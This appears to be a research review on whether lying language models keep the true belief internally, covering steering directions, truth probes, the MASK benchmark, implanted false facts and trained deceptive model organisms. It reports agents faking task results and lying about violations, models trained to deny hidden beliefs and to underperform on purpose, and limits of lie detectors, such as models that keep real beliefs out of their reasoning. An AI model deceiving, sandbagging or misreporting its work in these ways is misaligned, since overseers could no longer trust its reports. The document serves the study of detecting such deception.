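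Fayyazi and colleagues found another direction that did reduce false reports. They sampled many reports from the same point in an episode and subtracted the average activation over false reports from the average over honest ones. Everything before the report is identical, so the prompt cancels out. In 110 new episodes, adding this direction reduced false reports from 71% to 44%, while a random direction left them at 69%. In a replication, the rate fell from 77% to 52%. This direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the predictive one, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

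This separation is possible because the direction that best distinguishes honest from lying activations can differ from the direction that moves one group toward the other. As an invented example, suppose the two groups differ on average by (10, 1) in two dimensions, and within each group the variance is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.1, 1). If the noise is normally distributed, this classifier has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the difference of means. But the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.2. If we steer along the classifier's direction by the length of the difference of means, we move the activation by about (1, 10). That is a tenth of the gap in the first dimension and ten times the gap in the second, which pushes the second to values the model does not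 normally produce.

Something similar may happen with hallucination. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one direction that perfectly separates real subjects from made-up ones and another that makes the model decline to answer about the made-up ones. The second direction has an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector, and its cosine similarity with the first is 0.12 to 0.20 across four models.

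The detector in the agent study also depended heavily on the data used to fit it. Fayyazi and colleagues fitted it on two separate parts of the data and got almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity −0.02). Ying and colleagues likewise found several perpendicular truth directions. These results mean that many directions can predict the same labels, so a failure to steer along one of them is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

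At the strength that worked, the honesty direction also visibly degraded the text, and the reports failed the researchers' quality check. In the replication, false reports fell by 25 percentage points but honest disclosures rose by only 13, from 11% to 24%, which means that many of the prevented lies were not replaced by disclosures. Steering only the model's reasoning worked, but steering only the final report made the report repetitive. Steering didn't help in episodes that continued for longer after the violation, where the lies took other forms, and the lying rate went from 48% to 60%.

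Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, had more success with a simpler direction. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, often faked results when it couldn't complete a task, such as when a tool was broken. They subtracted the average activation in deceptive runs from the average in honest runs, and added the difference only when a separate detector predicted deception. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6% of 500 runs. Of the 216 deceptive runs that the detector flagged, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 honest runs it flagged by mistake became deceptive. They compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along a random direction, so we can't tell how many of the 121 changed only because the steering disturbed a close decision.

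### Restored truth or cancelled obedience

When steering changes a model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the knowledge must still be somewhere in the model, because the same vector is used for every question and can't contain the capital of Australia. But steering, like zeroing the MLP outputs, may have stopped the lie from forming, so this result doesn't show that the knowledge survives after a lie has formed.

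On Llama, the target method recovered 77% of the gap between the dishonest and honest prompts when it steered every token and 26% when it steered only the response, which supports this reading. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the reply begins. But steering every token also involves more edits, which could also explain the difference. A better comparison would steer only the instruction's tokens in one run and an equal number of the question's tokens in another. Campbell and colleagues' head patching is similarly ambiguous because they copied activations from runs with an honest instruction.

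The relevant facts were often in the prompt. In Luikham, Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios and in both agent studies, the model was told what had happened or could observe it directly. In the deployment example, the unsteered agent even stated in its reasoning that the deployment had already run. Steering could therefore raise honesty in these tests by making models repeat their context, without affecting any belief. Testing models on knowledge from training is stricter, and the evidence from such tests comes mainly from the 8B Llama model and the known facts in MASK.

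The table shows what three kinds of direction should do in situations that separate them.

| Situation | Cancels obedience | Favors honesty | Makes statements look truer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie about true and false statements | Correct answers to both | Correct answers to both | Same push on both |
| Told to answer in French | Answers in English | Answers in French | Answers in French |
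| Has a reason to deceive but no instruction | Little change | More honest | No consistent gain |
| Deceives by default, told to be truthful | Deceives again | Stays truthful | No consistent gain |

Whether steering makes a model more likely to affirm or deny a claim also depends on how the model uses the truth signal. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding a "yes" direction made Gemma more likely to deny claims about chakras after a conversation in which it had taken on a spiritual role.

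Only the third row has much evidence. Luikham's instructed direction reduced uninstructed omission from 49.7 to 17.4, and the agents in both October studies weren't told to lie either. A direction that only cancelled an instruction to lie shouldn't have helped in these cases. The directions could still have weakened the effect of the model's assigned role or of the incentive in its prompt, such as avoiding the factory's fines.

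*Can LLMs Lie?*, Luikham, and Herbster and colleagues don't report the French test or the reversed default. Some of Herbster and colleagues' benchmarks measure how well a model follows ordinary requests, and the mirror method barely lowered those scores. But that method leaves most ordinary tokens unchanged, so the scores don't show whether applying the direction in full would cancel a harmless instruction. The fixed method does apply it in full, and it lowered the scores, which could mean the model became less obedient or just less capable.

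*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) comes closest to measuring belief and disclosure separately. It steers along a "knowledge" direction in a model fine-tuned to keep a gender secret. This made the model reveal the secret more often than steering along a random direction of the same size did, but didn't change the model's belief, as expected if steering affected only disclosure. However, reveals increased whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction, which suggests that it acts more as a disturbance than as a variable for knowledge. The researchers used one random direction and 20 items per condition, and call the excess over the random direction "suggestive only".

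## Tests that separate a changed belief from a changed answer

To test whether a prompt has changed a model's belief, researchers first have to decide what counts as a belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) treats whether language models have beliefs as a mostly empirical question. Developers train models to predict text, but tracking the truth could help with that, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

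A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have found something other than a belief. Other properties, such as being easy to check online, coincide with truth on the statements that researchers can label confidently. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, probes trained on other topics were 37% to 41% accurate on negated science facts. Adding negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the science facts to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%.

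Even a probe that is always right may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is wrong about every stock. The forecaster can predict prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle follows his own advice when he buys stocks. Similarly, a probe trained under a lie instruction, with labels that follow the facts, could learn to reverse something the model treats as true.

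### Four criteria and a reversed readout

The same philosophers' later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposes four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readout is right about most of what the model should know.
- Coherence: related statements get compatible scores, and rewording a statement makes no difference.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding truth works across different subjects.
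- Use: the model relies on the representation when it works out what to write, in a way that suits a belief.

If an instruction to lie completely reverses a probe's readout, the readout no longer matches the facts. But the same would be true if the model believed something false and the probe read that belief correctly. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a probe that measures belief poorly from one that correctly measures a changed belief.

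Coherence is more useful here, as long as the test includes statements joined by "and". The table compares a full reversal with what a model would believe if it had consistently swapped its beliefs about two simple facts.

| Statement | Honest readout | Fully reversed readout | Coherent false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | False | False |
| Rome is in Egypt | False | True | True |
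| Paris is in France and Rome is in Egypt | False | True | False |

The reversed readout scores the combined statement as true and one of its parts as false, which is incoherent. Testing negations wouldn't reveal this, because a reversed readout still gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. So if the readout for combined statements reverses along with everything else, it is probably following the answer the instruction calls for, or the truth direction has turned. If the combined statement stays false while its parts swap scores, a changed belief becomes more plausible. The test isn't conclusive, because a model's real beliefs could also be incoherent.

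Under the uniformity criterion, the paper counts a direction whose sign depends on the subject matter as a different way of decoding. The same should apply when the sign depends on the instruction. A pooled probe that works under both honest and lying prompts does better on this criterion. The philosophers also accept that a more complicated decoder could be uniform, so one that checked the instruction before choosing a sign might qualify. But that decoder could be doing what the forecaster does with the uncle's advice, which is why the criterion of use matters.

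Whether a model uses a representation as a belief is hard to test, because the same belief can lead to opposite outputs. An honest model and a lying one both do better if they have the facts right. The paper gives the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation as a belief. Under a lie instruction, the equivalent test needs a task that depends on the fact but isn't covered by the instruction.

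*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* allows that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation, and leaves open how stable those beliefs must be. A change that disappears when the prompt is removed could therefore still be a change in belief.

### Asking again without pressure

The simplest test is to ask the model the same thing when it has no reason to lie. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues used 1,500 examples, each with a "pressure prompt" in which honesty conflicts with another goal. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A judge model extracted any definite claim from each answer, and a program compared the claims. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, the researchers treated the model as having no belief and didn't count its answer under pressure as a lie. They didn't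 count evasive answers as lies either.

Among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The automated labels matched manual labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

MASK asks its neutral questions without the pressure prompt. If that prompt had convinced the model of something false, the neutral answers would still reflect the old belief, and MASK would wrongly record a lie. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out obvious role-play, fictional settings and prompts that claim new evidence. This is sensible for a benchmark of lying, but it excludes many of the prompts whose effect on belief is in dispute.

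They also questioned GPT-4o within the same conversation. After it had replied to a pressure prompt, a follow-up message removed the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its persona, and asked about the reply. The model's reports of having lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is closer to the test we need because the original prompt is still in the context, but the follow-up also changes that context. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can respond to anything in its prompt, so no wording can reveal what it "really" thinks independently of the prompt. A model that had believed its claim until the persona ended would give the same report as one that had been lying.

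Researchers still check what a model believes by asking it again without the instruction to lie. In a case study on lie detection, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that labels a reply a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This label is reasonable for plain lie instructions, but it assumes that the instruction didn't change the model's belief.

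### Using a claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model applies a claim to other problems and whether it keeps the claim under challenge. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In one condition, they put the fact in a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. In another, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true.

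To test whether the models used a false fact, the researchers gave them tasks in which it mattered but didn't come up directly. For the false fact about cake, the tasks were writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models usually relied on the false fact, except when it was blatantly absurd. With both prompting and fine-tuning, truth probes also classified the false version as true and the real one as false for most kinds of fact.

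When Slocum and colleagues told each model to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept it. They conclude that the prompt had not changed the underlying belief.

When a prompted model gives up a fact under these challenges, its belief was weak or absent, but the result doesn't show which of the two. One of the challenges is an instruction to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This conflicts with the system prompt, and the model may just be following the more recent instruction. And if a model's only reason to accept a fact is that a document in its context asserts it, the model should give the fact up on learning that the document is unreliable.

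A model's firm defense of a claim doesn't establish that the model believes it. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study of role-play, models trained on bad medical advice defended false claims that their truth readout still classified as false. Test results can also depend on how the model is questioned. One of Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

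### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

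The "belief rate" is the share of responses in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Despite its low rate, the original model sometimes used the prompt. In a separate test, it acted on the false fact in 30% of responses but named the prompt as its source in most of them, leaving 8% in which it didn't.

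The researchers also applied a Jacobian lens to the models. This is a refinement of the logit lens that learns to translate each middle layer into the form used by the last one. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the decoded activations. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they were about as prominent with a false fact as with a true one.

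In these tests, a prompt came close to changing a belief only after the model had been trained to treat the tag as a source of facts. Even then, the model gave up its claims under challenge more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag raised the belief rate again, but it may have taught the model to hide its source without strengthening its belief.

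The lens also has limits. The original model rarely acted on the false facts as if they were its own knowledge, so the researchers gave it text written by the trained model and read its activations on that text. Some of the disbelief could have been a reaction to the text, though readings taken at the end of the tag gave similar results. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' probes scored the false facts as true in an ordinary prompted model. But the models and measures differ, and those probes read multiple-choice answers, where they scored false facts higher than in conversational sentences.

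### Models trained to err on a cue

The tests so far infer what a model knows from its answers or activations. With a "quirky" model, that knowledge is easier to establish in advance. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models so that they made systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and answered truthfully otherwise. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment and describes its important step, which is to train a probe only on prompts without "Bob" and then test whether it finds the correct answer on prompts with "Bob".

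The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.25 in untruthful ones, the probe would reach about 0.87. On questions harder than those in its training data, it recovered 75%. The probes worked especially well in middle layers, where their predictions usually matched what the model knew, regardless of what it output.

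This is good evidence that training a model to give wrong answers doesn't necessarily erase the correct ones or greatly change the direction that represents them. The test also avoids a problem with pooled probes, because its probe isn't trained on the untruthful context and so can't learn to correct for it.

But the design shows what knowledge the model has when "Bob" is absent, and assumes that this knowledge is still there when the name appears. The probe's success supports that assumption but doesn't show that the model uses the knowledge. The model might have learned to compute the wrong answer directly, with the right one left over from an earlier step. A fine-tuned reaction to a name may also work differently from an ordinary model's response to a new instruction.

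### Models with verified beliefs

*Did you lie?* questions whether models trained to deceive are lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex. The paper surveys seven families of publicly available "model organisms", which are models trained to show a particular problem so that others can study it. It found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

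They distinguish three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- Behavioral evidence comes from what the model says or does, including its written reasoning.
- Internal evidence comes from activations.
- Instillation evidence comes from how the model acquired the belief, through training or from its context.

Some researchers argue that a prompt can plausibly make a model believe a false claim if the claim is plausible, but that this is much less certain if the claim is obviously false. They also warn that a role-play prompt may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its false answer isn't a lie.

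The researchers rely mainly on behavioral evidence for their own 13 model organisms. They trained two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hold a hidden belief or pursue a hidden behavior and to deny it when asked. One version believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it. The researchers' main check that the models held these beliefs was to discard any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

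But they had trained the models on examples that included such reasoning, so the reasoning could have been a learned script. To check, they tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The models with a belief about gender applied it in 60% of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

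These are the results for four lie detectors that had worked on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
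| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Model that reads the chain of thought | not compared here | 0.82 |

Some of the drop comes from where the detectors set their thresholds. The AUROC of the probe trained on instructions fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The kind of lie also matters. When the researchers put the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it in, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, but the other probe and the classifier were still close to chance. Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain the failure of the "Did you lie?" probe better than the failures of the other two detectors.

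The researchers acknowledge that their verification is also circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they have to detect the belief, so they can only build model organisms whose lies are detectable in some setting. Here the evidence was in the chain of thought, which gives the model that reads it an advantage in detecting lies. A model that kept its real belief out of its reasoning would not have passed the selection.

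Haralambiev (2026) found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that even a good probe for inner conflict may have nothing to detect when training changes the model's stance itself.

### Disagreement without a lie

A probe can be right where a model's answer is wrong even if nothing has pushed the model to answer falsely. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions, without any instruction to lie. They sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

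- In confabulation, the model answers confidently and wrongly while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the direct answers do better on others.
- In what earlier work called "deception", the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong.

Most disagreements fell into the first two groups. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The answers must therefore have contained information the probe missed, so the probe wasn't just a more accurate reading of the same knowledge.

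Only one dataset, a collection of true and false claims called CREAK, had many cases of "deception". But GPT-J's answers there were 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing, while the probe was 71.0% accurate. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format and think a better one might change the result, especially on CREAK. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL to answer the questions, its answers on CREAK were 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the probe on the original model. The original prompt may just have been a poor way to extract information stored in the model.

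These models are small and old, but their results suggest a check for newer ones. Poor calibration can't explain a drop in accuracy from 95% to below 5% under a strong lie instruction, but it might explain why a model is right about half the time after false examples. In the latter case, researchers should check whether the probe and the answer both have high confidence before concluding that the model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one.

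### A flat-earther put through every test

Suppose a researcher gives a model the system prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asks whether the Earth is round. The model answers that the Earth is flat. The results below are invented examples that show what each kind of result could establish.

In a new conversation without the persona, the model answers that the Earth is round. This confirms that the fact is stored in its weights, which is consistent with all three accounts. The researcher then returns to the first conversation, announces that the role-play is over and asks again, and the model again answers "round". It may have been acting during the role-play, or it may have believed the Earth was flat until the role ended.

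Next, with the persona still in place, the researcher asks for code to calculate the flying distance from Santiago to Sydney. Code that treats the Earth as a sphere would show that the model can use the true fact under the persona prompt, which counts against a changed belief. Code based on a flat map is harder to interpret, because a model playing the role thoroughly would write it too. The researcher could add that the role applies only to conversation and ask again. If the new code uses a sphere, role-playing better explains the flat-map code, although the added sentence might also have changed the belief.

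How much we learn from challenging the model's answer depends on the character it is playing. A staunch flat-earther should resist objections, so we learn little if the model resists and more if it gives in. A modest character, such as Darwin in the role-play study, should give in, so we learn little if the model does.

If the model reasons before answering, it might write that the Earth is round but that it should answer as a flat-earther. That would be strong evidence of acting, provided the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning never mentions a round Earth, the model could believe the Earth is flat, or it could be staying in character while it reasons.

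To adapt the test with "Bob", the researcher would fine-tune a copy of the model to say that the Earth is flat whenever that name appears, train a probe without the name, and then apply it with the name present. But this would only be evidence about the copy. Testing the persona itself requires a probe trained on other claims, both with and without personas, and labeled by whether each claim is true. If this probe gives "the Earth is round" a probability of 0.97 while the model gives the answer "flat" 0.99, the two really disagree, but if the probe gives 0.55, the disagreement could just reflect the probe's uncertainty.

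| Test | Changed belief | Answer variable | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a new conversation | Round | Round | Round |
| End the role, then ask | Flat, or round if the belief ends with the role | Round | Round |
| Request distance code in the role | Flat map | Sphere, unless the act extends to code | Sphere, unless the act extends to code |
| Challenge the claim | Defends it unless persuaded | Depends on the character | Depends on the character |
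| Read the chain of thought | Treats the Earth as flat | May mention that it is round | May mention that it is round |
| Probe trained without the persona or cue | Scores "flat" higher | Scores "round" higher until the answer dominates | Scores "round" higher until the turn passes 90 degrees |
| Probe trained with and without personas | Fails on this claim | Works | Works, unless the directions are opposite |
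| Compare a confident probe with a confident answer | They agree | They disagree | They disagree, if the probe fits the new direction |
| Remove the part of the signal that carries the answer | Other uses of the fact were already wrong | The false answer stops and other uses survive | The false answer and other uses weaken together |

### Pairs that no single test separates

The answer-variable and rotation accounts make almost the same predictions in every row except the last. Under both accounts, the model still has the fact, so asking again, challenging the claim and giving the model related work can't distinguish them. Probes can't either, because the same activations fit both accounts. Only intervening to change the answer and then measuring other uses of the fact could distinguish them. The steering experiments described earlier mostly measured only the answer.

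A changed belief is easier to distinguish from the other two accounts, but only with some test results. Code that uses a sphere is evidence against a changed belief, while code that uses a flat map fits all three accounts. If a pooled probe still finds "round", that is evidence against the model having completely lost the fact, but the signal might be a remnant the model no longer uses. A probe that fails to find it might have been trained on the wrong data.

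The hardest case would be a model that treats the Earth as flat in every task in the conversation while a probe can still read that the Earth is round. By the criterion of use, the model would believe in that conversation that the Earth is flat, and the truth that the probe reads wouldn't count as a belief. A defender of the answer-variable account could reply that the model is playing a role consistently and would use the true fact again if a task gave it enough reason to. A researcher would have to find such a task, without telling the model to leave its role, to decide between the two views.
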